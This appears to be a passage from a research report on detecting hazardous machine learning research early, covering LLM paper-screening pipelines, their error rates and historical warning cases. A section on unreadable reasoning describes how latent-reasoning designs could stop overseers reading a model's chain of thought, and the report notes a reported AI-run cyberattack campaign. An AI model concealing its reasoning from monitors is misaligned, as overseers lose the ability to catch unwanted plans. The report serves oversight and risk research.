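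Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *BackTrend*, came closest to testing what a hazard scan needs. They traced 25 established AI topics back to 66 weak signals, the small, early directions that had led to them. They then gave seven AI systems the name of each topic and asked which early directions mattered, using evidence from before 2024. The best system's top ten answers covered 18.5% of the signals. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 10.1%.

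The F1 score makes the systems look worse than they are. Zhou and colleagues asked for at least ten answers each time, but only about two were correct on average, so even a system that found every correct answer would score no more than about 36%. Two people also checked a sample of the answers marked wrong and thought about half were plausible. However, the systems were given the name of the topic that would become important, which a real scanner would not have.

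More searching helped only up to a point. One agent covered 6.6% of the signals with no searches, 18.2% with up to eight rounds of searching and 10.4% with no limit. The common errors, which human participants in horizon scans also make, were drifting to a neighbouring problem and answering at the wrong level of detail.

A wrong forecast can also be convincing. *ForeSci* (Tian, Yin and colleagues, 2026) set 500 tasks in four areas of AI. These included choosing which direction would gain momentum and ranking projects for a research team. The study compared language models alone with agents that searched a library of older papers. With GPT-5.2, the agents scored only slightly higher than the model alone on agreement with later developments (0.636 to 0.648, compared with 0.619). They gained more on persuasiveness (about 0.745, compared with 0.688).

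In one case an agent using another model backed its answer with good evidence but ranked last a problem that turned out to be the top priority. Tian and colleagues call this "pseudo-foresight". It would be a serious problem for a scan, because a busy specialist who sees a well-referenced warning may not check whether the references support it. Extra checks between gathering evidence and deciding raised agreement with later developments slightly, by 0.028.

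The models tested in all four benchmarks have since been replaced, and newer ones may do better. But earlier progress on forecasting was slow. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the score for how detailed proposed solutions were rose from 2.9 to 6.2 out of 10 between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, while the score for how well they matched the method that actually worked rose only from 2.2 to 3.3. For now, language models seem more useful for suggesting how a research direction might develop than for predicting whether it will.

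### Why growth is a poor guide to harm

Like the defence agencies' tools, all of these methods predict growth, attention or scientific success, not harm. Khanbayov and Kurban flagged 71 of 223 topics (32%). If danger is unrelated to growth, their criteria would flag about a third of the dangerous topics and a third of the harmless ones. Their watch list for 2026–2028 includes AI agents, which could be dangerous. It also includes mechanistic interpretability, the study of the calculations inside a model, which would probably make AI easier to oversee.

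A dangerous direction can also stay small. One good paper and a free program may be enough to let thousands of people remove a model's refusals, even if few papers follow. Gracia's rule would never count such a topic as fast-growing. *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth* leaves out clusters with fewer than 20 papers in the past year because their growth is too erratic to predict.

Growth in the number of papers on a method does not show that the method works. Gracia found that early growth in papers did no better than chance at separating 109 drug molecules that survived from 16 that were abandoned. In machine learning, a topic may also grow because many people are working on defences, which is good news.

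Growth forecasts are more useful once someone has identified a danger. If experts are worried about ten directions and have time to study three, they should probably start with those likely to grow fastest, along with any in which a single paper could do serious harm.

The forecasts also look two or three years ahead without distinguishing a topic that will take off next month from one that will take off in three years. Yearly conference counts are also slow to reveal a new topic. Suppose researchers invent a hazardous method in January 2027, and the five conferences accept 4 papers on it that year and 12 the next. Khanbayov and Kurban's criteria could not flag it until the 2028 papers were in, nearly two years after the invention. Their watch list came out in June 2026 with reasoning as its strongest signal, but anyone had been able to download DeepSeek-R1, a powerful reasoning model, since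 January 2025.

Monthly preprint counts would show a rise sooner but would be much noisier. A topic that goes from one paper in May to three in June has tripled, but hundreds of other topics have also tripled by chance.

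## Can software pick out the hazardous papers?

Growth doesn't reliably indicate harm, so somebody still has to look at what new papers contain, though software could do the first reading. Language models already sort papers by topic cheaply and fairly well. Sorting them by hazard is harder, and hardly anyone has checked how well models do it.

A triage pipeline usually has five stages:

1. **Collection:** software downloads the new papers, or at least their titles and abstracts.
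2. **Filtering:** a cheap test discards most of them.
3. **Scoring:** a language model scores the rest against written criteria and flags those with high scores.
4. **Human reading:** specialists read the flagged papers and decide which ones matter.
5. **Correction:** the team looks for papers that the software missed and adjusts the filter and the criteria.

Losses compound across the stages. If the filter, the model and the specialists each catch 90% of the hazardous papers that reach them, the pipeline catches 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%.

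### Collecting and filtering

Titles and abstracts are easy to collect. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, gathered 69,344 papers from ten AI conferences and dropped only 54 for lack of a usable abstract. But abstracts leave out appendices and code, and a better model at a later stage can't make up for that.

Schmidt, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval*, tested a sorting tool on past scans by the UK's national centre for scanning health technology. In one scan, analysts had needed to look up facts about rare diseases that were missing from the collected records. The tool, which had only those records, did no better than random ordering.

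The simplest filter keeps a paper if it contains a word from a list. This is fast, and anyone can see why a paper passed, but it misses papers that use other words. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* relied on keywords in arXiv titles and links from company websites. A reader then listed papers it had missed, most of which had neither a listed keyword in the title nor a link on the company's site.

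An embedding filter compares meanings instead. Like KeyBERT, it represents texts as numbers, and it ranks new texts by how close they are to known relevant ones. In Schmidt and colleagues' tool, analysts start with a few relevant items, read the top-ranked results, and mark the relevant ones. The tool then ranks the rest again.

In simulations on 12 datasets from past scans and four from published reviews, the best version could have cut the reading by about 65% while still finding 95% of the relevant items. Analysts in a live scan wouldn't save that much, because they can't know when they have reached 95%. When Schmidt and colleagues added a statistical rule for deciding when to stop, the saving fell to 20%, which is more realistic.

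The tool also did worst on vague and distant items, which are the ones horizon scanners most want. On news about quantum technology in health care, the basic version saved almost nothing. Adding a language model raised the saving to 29%, and leaving out the vague and distant items raised it to 50%. These figures come from only one set of articles, but a scan for hazardous research directions would be looking largely for vague and distant items.

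Keyword filters may soon be unnecessary. Labelling abstracts with language models now costs so little that a team can afford to run a cheap model on every abstract and a better one on those the first doesn't rule out. Silva screened papers in two stages like this for about 81% less than a single detailed pass over all of them would have cost.

### Scoring against written criteria

A language model can screen papers without training examples if someone writes down what to look for, but how well it does depends heavily on the wording. For *SciLitBench*, Zabaleta and Lin (2026) retrieved 42,981 records for a real literature review, labelled 2,000 of them by hand, and used that sample to compare 22 models. They scored the models on a combination of precision and recall that gives recall more weight. Asking whether each abstract met the inclusion criteria raised the score by 17% over a generic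 question, and making the model also consider reasons for exclusion raised it by 29%. For hazards, a criterion such as "makes a model's reasoning unreadable" would probably work better with a note to exclude papers that only measure how readable the reasoning is.

Zabaleta and Lin then pooled the votes of their best models and chose a voting rule that caught every relevant paper in a test set, with a precision of 27.5%. The rule reduced human reading by about 90%. The recall figure is uncertain because only 52 of the 2,000 hand-labelled records were relevant.

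They ran the voting rule on the other 40,981 records, then re-read a random 500 of the 36,816 it rejected and found two relevant papers. If that rate held across all the rejected records, the rule would have missed about 147 relevant papers, compared with the 1,819 it found, so recall was probably nearer 93% than 100%. Because this estimate is based on only two misses, recall could plausibly have been anywhere from 77% to 99%.

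Recall is lower when the criteria require more judgement. Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026), in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, screened 1,131 records for research on the social meaning of people's gaze. A paper could mention eye tracking without being relevant, or be relevant without using the expected terms. An experienced reviewer, a team of four trained assistants and two runs of GPT-5.4 each kept 42–45% of the records and found 82–83% of the 316 papers known to be eligible. True recall may be lower, since nobody checked the full text of papers that all the main screeners had rejected.

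The model matched trained people, but both missed more than one in six eligible papers. The two GPT-5.4 runs used the same instructions but gave different results on 94 records, including 29 eligible papers that only one run kept. Keeping every paper that either run kept would have raised recall to about 87%, but would have required some extra reading.

### A screen of 52,713 biology preprints

The closest thing to a working hazard screen is in biology. For *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected the titles and abstracts of two years of papers from bioRxiv, a biology preprint server. They filtered these by keyword, mainly the names of dangerous organisms and toxins from US and international control lists.

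| Stage | Preprints |
|---|---|
| Collected, 2024–2025 | 52,713 |
| Kept by the keyword filter | 2,361 |
| Scored by the model (the most recent) | 1,000 |
| Flagged | 232 |

GPT-4.1 scored each of the 1,000 preprints from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Nine of the criteria covered dual-use research of concern, such as making a pathogen resistant to treatment. Three covered enhanced pathogens or ones that could cause a pandemic, and five covered practical details that might help someone misuse the work. The model scored every paper three times, with the criteria in a different order each time, and a paper was flagged if its average score on any criterion was at least 3.

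The dual-use criteria flagged 114 papers, the pandemic criteria 142 and the practical-detail criteria 53. Thirteen papers met all three sets of criteria. If the other 1,361 papers that passed the filter were similar, the screen would flag about 23 preprints a month, which one specialist could read in a day.

A flag alone is weak evidence that a paper is dangerous. One of the pandemic criteria is only that the research involves a pathogen that could spread widely among people, so a harmless vaccine study might meet it. Sharma and colleagues say they do not consider the flagged papers dangerous. One flagged paper was a legitimate study of how a bat coronavirus infects cells. They did not compare the screen's results with expert judgements on a large scale, so its precision and recall are unknown.

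They ran two checks on papers that should score low. A random 500 of the preprints that the filter had rejected averaged 0.020 across the 17 criteria, and 500 random arXiv papers averaged 0.001. This shows that the model doesn't give high scores indiscriminately, but it is weak evidence of what the filter missed. An average of 0.020 over 500 papers and 17 criteria comes to 170 points in total. That would be reassuring if 170 papers had one point each, but not if 17 papers had ten points each.

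The sample was also small for the purpose. The filter rejected 50,352 preprints. If 100 of them were hazardous, a random sample of 500 would contain one on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none. The filter's list of agents also omits mousepox, so the Australian mousepox paper would have passed only if its abstract contained another listed term.

### Would the model give the same score twice?

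Sharma and colleagues measured how well the three runs agreed with a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The correction for chance matters when flags are rare. Suppose a model screens 100 papers twice and flags five each time, but only three are the same. The runs disagree on four papers, so they agree on 96%. But if the flags were random, the runs would still disagree on only about 9.5% of papers. Alpha is 1 − 4 ÷ 9.5, or 0.58, which is mediocre. The version Sharma and colleagues used also treats a change from 0 to 5 as a bigger disagreement than a change from 2 to 3.

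Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, recommends at least 0.80 for reliable conclusions and at least 0.67 for tentative ones. For GPT-4.1, alpha ranged from 0.33 to just under 0.80 across the 17 criteria, and eight criteria reached 0.67. The lowest values were for practical details, which are arguably the most important for a screen to get right.

Inconsistencies in the paper make some of these results hard to use. Weaponisation is the eighth dual-use criterion in the figure of scores but the ninth in the table of alphas, where scaled production is eighth. The alpha for weaponisation could therefore be 0.53, which is too low even for tentative conclusions, or 0.67, which is just high enough for them. The table also lists a second model, GPT-OSS 120B, as having ten criteria at 0.67 or above, but only five of the values printed for it are that high.

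The gap between the two models is a bigger problem. On the filtered preprints, GPT-4.1 gave an average score of 1.16 and GPT-OSS gave 0.19, about a sixth as much. Each was fairly consistent with itself on many criteria, but they can't both be right about how serious the papers are. With a fixed threshold of 3, the number of flags would probably depend heavily on which model the team chose. The team could set a different threshold for each model, but to choose those thresholds it would need papers that experts had already judged.

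A model can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong. In *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening*, Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues (2026) trained a small model that gave the same answers in every run and missed the same relevant papers each time, about 9% of them.

### How many false alarms would arXiv produce?

Suppose arXiv receives 40,000 papers in a month and 20 of them are hazardous. A screen that catches 90% of the hazardous papers and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 18 hazardous papers and about 400 harmless ones, a precision of about 4%. At 15 minutes per paper, specialists would need about 105 hours to read all the flagged papers.

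The table changes one number at a time.

| Change | Hazardous papers flagged | False alarms | Precision | Hours of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 of 20 | 400 | 4.3% | 105 |
| Catches 100% | 20 of 20 | 400 | 4.8% | 105 |
| Catches 50% | 10 of 20 | 400 | 2.4% | 103 |
| Wrongly flags 0.1% | 18 of 20 | 40 | 31% | 15 |
| Wrongly flags 6% | 18 of 20 | 2,399 | 0.7% | 604 |
| 200 papers are hazardous | 180 of 200 | 398 | 31% | 145 |

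The cost depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate. At 1%, one full-time specialist could do the reading, but at 6% it would take nearly four. A rate of 1% may be optimistic, since Zabaleta and Lin's voting rule wrongly flagged about 6% of irrelevant records and Yamoah and colleagues' model wrongly flagged almost 14%.

A classifier that works well when its targets are common can be wrong about most of the papers it flags when they are rare. Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, trained a classifier to recognise papers from paper mills, companies that sell fabricated manuscripts. It caught 87% of them, and wrongly flagged 4% of genuine papers in one test and 1% in another. Scancar and colleagues estimate that if a tenth of cancer papers came from paper mills, about 70% of its flags would be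 correct. With the same error rates and one target in 2,000 papers, only 1–4% of its flags would be correct.

Language models that review papers for quality have similar trouble. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) tested several ways of using them on submissions to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. At realistic acceptance rates, the best method beat a policy of rejecting every paper by only 0.3 percentage points, and on another measure of quality no method beat that policy.

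Misses add no reading time, but the scan exists to prevent them. How much they matter depends on whether they are random. Suppose the 20 hazardous papers belong to five research directions, with four papers in each. If misses were independent, a screen that catches half of the papers would still find at least one from a given direction 94% of the time. But papers in the same direction tend to use the same terms and cite the same work, so a screen that misses one may well miss all four.

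### Reading the flags and correcting the filter

Specialists make mistakes as well. Suppose each one judges 90% of papers correctly. Of the 418 flagged papers, a single reader would confirm about 16 of the 18 hazardous ones but also mark 40 harmless ones as hazardous, so fewer than a third of the papers on the resulting list would be hazardous. If a second reader then checked those 56 papers independently, about 15 hazardous and four harmless ones would remain. The second reading is worth doing because it takes only 14 hours, though it loses another hazardous paper or two.

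Real readers may agree less than this. ICLR reviewers can flag a submission for ethical concerns. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, found 2,498 flagged papers among 47,893 submissions and read the reviews of 25 of them closely. In most cases, only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the concern. The flags also cover fairness and privacy, among other things, so they don't directly test how well people recognise hazards. They are still the most obvious existing labels for training a hazard classifier, but they look noisy.

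The last stage is to find out what the pipeline missed, and the usual method of reading a sample of the rejected papers does not work well here. Zabaleta and Lin could learn something from 500 rejected records because relevant papers were fairly common. In the arXiv example, the screen rejects about 39,600 papers, and only two are hazardous. Specialists would have to read about 20,000 rejected papers to find each miss, which would take about 5,000 hours at 15 minutes per paper.

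It takes less work to estimate how many hazardous papers were missed by running a second screen that works differently and comparing the results. Suppose specialists confirm 18 hazardous papers from the first screen and 15 from the second, with 12 on both lists. The second screen caught 12 of the first screen's 18, or two-thirds. If its 15 papers are also two-thirds of all the hazardous ones, there are about 22 or 23 in total. The two screens together found 21, so one or two are still missing. This assumes that the screens' mistakes are unrelated. Two language models trained on much the same text may overlook the same papers, which would make the estimate too low.

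The team can also follow the references of each confirmed paper, add any new terms to the filter, and rerun it on old papers, because a hazard may become clear only later. For example, a method for making models conceal their reasoning might deserve a score of 1 while it works only on toy models and a 4 once it works on large ones, even though the paper's abstract hasn't changed.

### Why machine learning is harder to screen than biology

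A paper on Ebola virus has to name the virus, so a filter can find it. Machine learning has no agreed list of hazards to search for, and its most obvious warning words are ambiguous. "Jailbreak", the usual term for a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training, appears in papers on both attacks and defences. A paper on models that reason in strings of numbers, the earlier example, would be even harder to find, since its authors would probably describe the work as efficient reasoning.

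Authors often don't mention misuse at all. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks and found that only 57% recognised that the work could be used for harm as well as good. The danger is hard to overlook in that subject, and an abstract has much less room to discuss misuse than a whole paper.

A field's vocabulary can also hide a use. Researchers in computer vision, the field of programs that interpret images, often count people as "objects", according to *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (2023). A paper on tracking objects may therefore be useful for surveillance without containing the word "surveillance". In a random sample from the same project, 90% of the papers extracted data about humans, Nature Asia reports. Unlike a keyword filter, a language model would detect that a program for tracking objects can track people. But if it flagged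 every paper with this potential use, it would flag much of computer vision.

Some hazards also come from combining papers. Suppose one paper shows that a small model can reason in numbers, another makes the method work on large models, and a third releases free code. A model that reads one abstract at a time might give each a 2, below the threshold, even though the three together deserve a 4. Checking every pair among 40,000 papers would take about 800 million comparisons, so the team would have to group related papers first and ask the model what each group would make possible if the research succeeded. Citation clusters and merged keywords could supply the groups, though the papers in a new direction may be scattered across several groups.

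To pick out hazardous papers, software needs a model that can judge how harmless-looking work might be misused. *Malicious Repurposing of Open Science Artefacts by Using Large Language Models* (2026) tried this with 51 papers on language processing and concluded that models are not yet fair or reliable judges of such risks. The sample is small and newer models may do better, but the study tests the necessary skill directly.

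### Is there a validated classifier for machine learning?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a classifier that identifies hazardous machine learning papers and shown that it works. Existing classifiers sort papers by topic. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of CSET, used a commercial language model to find papers on subjects such as AI chips, and ETO's *New features* describes checks against sets of papers labelled by experts. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026) compared the topics that two models and a human annotator assigned to papers about trustworthy language software. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement much like alpha, was 0.72 between one model and the annotator and 0.79 between the other model and the annotator.

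There are also several classifiers for AI safety research, but a hazard scan needs almost the opposite. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* identified 2,328 safety papers at three leading conferences between 2019 and 2026, 4.2% of all accepted papers. Most of those papers presumably try to reduce danger. Silva's model put each paper into exactly one class: ethics, safety, reliability or general machine learning. A paper on faster reasoning in numbers would most likely be in the general class, with the great majority of harmless papers.

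Testing a hazard classifier properly would take a modest amount of expert time. A random sample of 1,000 papers would typically contain at most one hazardous paper, so the testers would have to collect suspected cases deliberately and mix them with harmless papers that look similar, such as work on defences. If three experts each spent 15 minutes on each of 500 papers, without seeing the model's scores, the labelling would take 375 hours. Getting the experts to agree on what counts as hazardous would be harder. If their agreement, measured by alpha, were low, a poor test result might reflect inconsistent labels rather than a fault in the software.

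## Which dangers in machine learning were seen early, and which late?

Nobody has scanned machine learning for hazards long enough to have a track record, but several dangers in the field are old enough to put on a timeline. This section compares five of them by when the key paper appeared, when the first prominent public warning came, when wide use or harm began, and what anyone did about it.

### Synthetic faces and video

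In June 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues at the University of Montreal published *Generative Adversarial Nets*, in which they trained two neural networks against each other. One generated images, the other was trained to distinguish them from real photographs, and the first improved by learning to produce images that the second misclassified as real. The early faces were small, grey and blurry, but by the end of 2018 researchers using the same idea could produce portraits that many people took for photographs.

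In July 2017, Greg Allen and Taniel Chan gave one of the first prominent warnings that AI would make convincing audio and video forgeries cheap, in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a study for Harvard's Belfer Center. About five months later, in December, the news site Motherboard reported that a Reddit user called "deepfakes" was putting actresses' faces into pornographic videos.

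Anyone scanning for face-swapping by following the 2014 paper would have been watching the wrong literature. The anonymous hobbyist who posted face swaps on Reddit relied mainly on an older kind of network. The 2014 method mattered more for generating portraits of people who do not exist.

By 2020, deepfakes were linked to several kinds of harm. *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy, 2020) lists a fraudster who got about $243,000 by cloning the voice of a company's chief executive, another who got about $287,000 with a fake video, fake sexual videos of real women, and generated portraits on fake profiles used for disinformation and espionage. In Gabon, a false belief that a genuine video of the president was a deepfake contributed to a failed military coup. A scan for harm done by forgeries could easily have missed this case because the video was genuine.

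Reddit banned the face-swapped pornography in February 2018. The US Congress did not pass the Take It Down Act until 2025, more than seven years after the Motherboard story. The act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people, real or fake, without their consent, and requires websites to remove them on request.

### GPT-2 and the argument over a false alarm

In February 2019 OpenAI described GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. It published the paper and a small version of the model, and announced the same day that it was withholding the largest version because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam.

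Critics in the field accused OpenAI of seeking publicity and of keeping the largest version of GPT-2 from the academics who could have studied its risks. Later events gave them some support. In August 2019, two graduate students at Brown University released a model of about the same size, which they said took about $50,000 of computing to train. OpenAI released its own in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

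The warning about GPT-2 was right if it was about the research direction, but it looks like a false alarm if it was about GPT-2 itself. GPT-2 went off topic too often to be much use to a propagandist, who could hire people to write better text. But ChatGPT, a much more capable descendant, came into wide use after November 2022, and by May 2023 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had found 49 sites that seemed to consist mostly of AI-written articles.

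OpenAI should get only partial credit for this warning. In 2019 it was fairly safe to predict that machines that write well would be used to deceive people, but harder to predict when. Someone who expected it to happen that year would have prepared almost four years too soon. Still, the lack of misuse in the first nine months was weak evidence against the warning, because a research direction can become dangerous long after one of its models has proved harmless.

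### Toxic molecules from a drug-design model

The Spiez Laboratory is the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats. It runs a conference series called Convergence, where scientists and arms-control specialists look for developments in chemistry and biology that might affect the treaties banning chemical and biological weapons. For the 2021 meeting it invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that designs drugs with machine learning, to talk about how its technology could be misused.

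The company's researchers had not previously considered whether their software could be used to design poisons. They tested this while preparing the talk, and in under six hours the software proposed about 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic, including some known chemical weapons. Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported the test in March 2022 in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*. They did not make any of the molecules, and they withheld the list.

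Chemists had been designing molecules with this general kind of model since at least October 2016, when Rafael Gómez-Bombarelli and colleagues posted an influential preprint. The prominent warning came more than five years later, from people who had worked in the field throughout that time.

The severity of this danger is debatable. To turn a predicted poison into a weapon, an attacker must still make it, test it and deliver it, and copying a known nerve agent would be simpler. But a new molecule might not be on the lists that officials use to control chemicals. No attack using such a model is publicly known, so the lead time of this warning cannot yet be measured.

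This is the only one of the five cases in which an organised scan plainly produced the warning. The laboratory got the warning by asking people who had a powerful tool to think about how someone could abuse it, rather than by reading papers. The biology questionnaires work in roughly the same way. The Australian mousepox team had no such prompt and learned of the danger from its results.

### AI-run cyberattacks

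In February 2018, 26 authors led by Miles Brundage and Shahar Avin published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which grew out of a workshop in Oxford a year earlier. They considered only technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years. Their main argument about computer security was that some attacks were rare because they took a lot of skilled labour, such as writing a convincing message to one particular victim or searching a program for flaws, and that AI could do this work cheaply.

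The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence warned in February 2018 that AI could automate cyberattacks, but evidence that language models could do this came much later. In February 2024 Richard Fang and colleagues showed that agents built on GPT-4 could break into test websites without human help. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its model Claude against about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80–90% of the work. Only a few of the attempts succeeded. Anthropic had detected the campaign that September, seven years and seven months after the 2018 warning.

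The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has since measured how fast the ability is growing. A model first beat the institute's small, weakly defended test network in April 2026. About eight months later, in December, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated network in every completed run. However, that test had no active defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

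The 2018 warning was right about the direction and a little early on the timing. It left plenty of time to act. Governments and companies used some of that time to build ways of measuring the danger, but did much less to make ordinary organisations harder to break into.

### Reasoning that people cannot read

The running example of a model that reasons in strings of numbers has a real counterpart called Coconut, a method in which a model feeds its internal numbers back to itself. Shibo Hao and colleagues, most of them at Meta, published it in December 2024. They built it on GPT-2, a very small model by 2024 standards, and tested it on school mathematics and logic puzzles.

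In July 2025 about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, universities and other organisations published a joint statement, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They called reading a model's chain of thought (its written-out reasoning) an imperfect but valuable way to catch the model planning something its developers don't want. They warned that developers could lose this ability by adopting designs like Coconut, or by training models in ways that reward reasoning for looking good. They asked developers to measure how well people can monitor their models' reasoning and to consider the results before training or releasing a model.

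The statement came about seven months after the Coconut paper, though individual researchers had raised parts of the problem earlier. Nobody appears to have publicly traced a serious incident to reasoning that overseers could not read, so the time between the warning and the first such incident cannot yet be measured.

The statement remains voluntary, with no deadline or penalty. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a later paper by OpenAI researchers, reported in December 2025 that most of the leading models they tested were still fairly easy to monitor. But that result is a year old, and a company could change its methods between models without telling anyone.

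### Did detection fail, or the response?

| Case | Key paper | Prominent warning | Wide use or harm | Lead time | What anyone did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic faces and video | June 2014 | July 2017 | December 2017 | 5 months | Reddit ban in 2018, US law in 2025 |
| GPT-2 and AI-written text | February 2019 | February 2019 | November 2022 | 3 years 9 months | OpenAI withheld the largest model for nine months |
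| Toxic molecules | October 2016 | March 2022 | No known attack | Not yet known | Authors withheld the molecules |
| AI-run cyberattacks | February 2024 | February 2018 | September 2025 | 7 years 7 months | Testing by companies and governments |
| Unreadable reasoning | December 2024 | July 2025 | No known harm | Not yet known | Voluntary statement, some testing |

Researchers were slow to recognize the dangers of synthetic video and of using machine learning to design toxic molecules. Both methods had been public for years before anyone gave a prominent warning, and most of the people who understood them were thinking about something else. Reading more papers might not have helped much. Someone who read the 2014 paper on generative adversarial networks when it appeared would have seen blurry grey faces, and would have needed to ask what would happen if they became sharp. The Spiez Laboratory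 asked the drug designers a similar sort of question about their own work.

For the other three, detection went reasonably well but the response was weaker. The cyberattack warning was public for more than seven years. OpenAI's precaution with GPT-2 lasted nine months and applied only to OpenAI, so two students could get around it. The statement on readable reasoning depends on competitors voluntarily giving up a method that might make their models cheaper or better.

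An extra three years of warning about deepfakes might also have made little difference to Congress, which took more than seven years to act after newspapers reported the harm. It might have helped Reddit more, since Reddit acted within two months of the press reports and could have written its rules beforehand.

All of these warnings came from insiders worried about their own work or from specialists at a meeting. None seems to have come from software or a count of papers, but that may only mean that nobody was running such software on machine learning to look for hazards.

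### Why these cases cannot give a hit rate

People warned of all five dangers, and three of the warnings have come at least partly true. Neither number measures how good the field is at foresight, since the cases are on the list partly because somebody warned about them.

Suppose that over a decade people warned of 100 dangers from machine learning, 10 of which came about, and that 30 serious harms occurred, including those 10. The warnings then have a precision of 10% and a recall of 33%. A writer looking for instructive examples would probably choose from the 10 foreseen harms, since they make the best stories, and would find that in that sample every warning was right and every harm was foreseen.

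*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* also contains a fictional story, meant as an illustration, in which a cleaning robot carries a bomb into a finance ministry. Nothing like it is known to have happened, and people who praise the report's foresight usually cite its discussion of cyberattacks instead.

The dates are also easier to adjust than they look. The table dates AI-run cyberattacks from a 2024 paper on language models, which makes the 2018 warning six years early. But in August 2016 the US defence research agency DARPA held a contest in which programs found and patched software flaws by themselves. If the contest is used as the starting date instead, the warning came a year and a half late. Someone has warned of nearly everything, so anyone who searches backwards for the first warning will usually find one.

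A complete register of past harms would remove some of this bias, but none exists. Aliman and colleagues point out that some incidents go unnoticed, some go unreported, and collectors overlook others. They add that people can't predict new dangers even from a good record, since someone may invent a form of malice that has no precedent. To learn more from each incident, they suggest asking how it could plausibly have gone worse. For the voice-cloning fraud, one might ask what would have happened if the caller had imitated a defence minister during a crisis. Such questions give scanners new things to look for, but they don't show how often scanners are right.

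For a hit rate, people have to write down what they expect before it happens.

### Watching for canaries

*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes choosing research milestones as early warning signs for AI, much as coal miners carried canaries because bad air affected the birds first. Each milestone, once reached, makes many later advances possible. The three-step method starts from an event that people want warning of.

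1. **List the milestones.** Experts say what would have to be achieved before the event could happen. The organisers ask each expert only about things that expert knows. A machine learning researcher, for example, describes the limits of the methods he or she uses every day, and the organisers turn each limit into a milestone.
2. **Map the dependencies.** The experts draw arrows between milestones. An arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows further progress on B. They can draw separate maps and merge them in a discussion, or build one together and vote where they disagree.
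3. **Pick the canaries.** These are milestones with many arrows leading out of them, or bottlenecks that everything later has to pass through.

Suppose the event is a company selling a powerful model that reasons in numbers. A very simple map might look like this:

| Milestone | Leads to |
|---|---|
| A. Small models solve puzzles by reasoning in numbers | B |
| B. The method works on large models | C, D and E |
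| C. It beats reasoning in words at programming | F |
| D. It costs much less to run than reasoning in words | F |
| E. AI agents pass strings of numbers to one another | None |
| F. A company sells a powerful model that uses it | None |

The canary is B, because three arrows lead out of it and there is no other way to reach F. C and D are less useful because either might be enough alone, so a team that watched only C could be surprised. A is also a bottleneck, but it has already happened, so it can't give further warning.

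A scan could use such a map straight away. The team could ask software to find papers that report progress on B, which is a much clearer criterion than "hazardous papers". Cremer and Whittlestone similarly suggest automatically tracking publications relevant to each canary and using prediction platforms to forecast when somebody will reach it. They would also rather watch a few canaries too many than miss one.

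Their two illustrations are more ambitious. In the first, the event is large-scale manipulation of voters. Organisers would interview people who run online political campaigns, and might learn that targets stop replying once they realise they are talking to a bot. The bots' language skills would then be a bottleneck, and language experts would map the steps towards improving them. The suggested canary is sentiment analysis, or working out from a text how its writer feels.

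The second event is AI that performs as well as an average adult on the mental abilities needed for economically useful work. Cremer and Whittlestone used interviews with 25 experts about the limits of machine learning to draw their own map and choose three candidates. One was flexible memory, which they thought would let a system keep learning and revise old conclusions. Another was the ability to use concepts that are not visible in a scene, such as number or intention. The third was representing inputs as separate, abstract parts that a system can recombine, which they thought would help with grammar and mathematics.

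These three would be hard to watch for because their descriptions are too vague. They don't settle, for example, whether a chatbot that stores notes about its user has flexible memory, so two observers could disagree for years about whether that warning sign had appeared. Milestone B above has the same problem until somebody defines "works" and "large".

A deeper objection is that abilities may not arrive in the order shown by the map's arrows. Cremer and Whittlestone assume that abilities arrive in sequence, as they do in animals and children. But the GPT-2 paper showed one model, trained only to predict text, beginning to translate, summarise and answer questions all at once. If a single larger training run can reach six milestones in a month, the order on the map gives no warning. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge part of this problem, saying that the method needs a time lag between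 a canary and what follows, and that in some cases progress could be very rapid.

They name other limits too. The method can't identify which events to worry about, so it suits issue-centred scanning better than exploratory scanning. Experts will be unsure of many of the map's arrows. A good map might also speed up what it warns of by showing researchers which problem to solve next. And the method had not been tried properly when they wrote, because they drew the map themselves instead of having a group of experts debate it.

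One milestone that people named in advance has since been reached. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture connected with how prime numbers are distributed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, called it the mathematical result that people had named beforehand as "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

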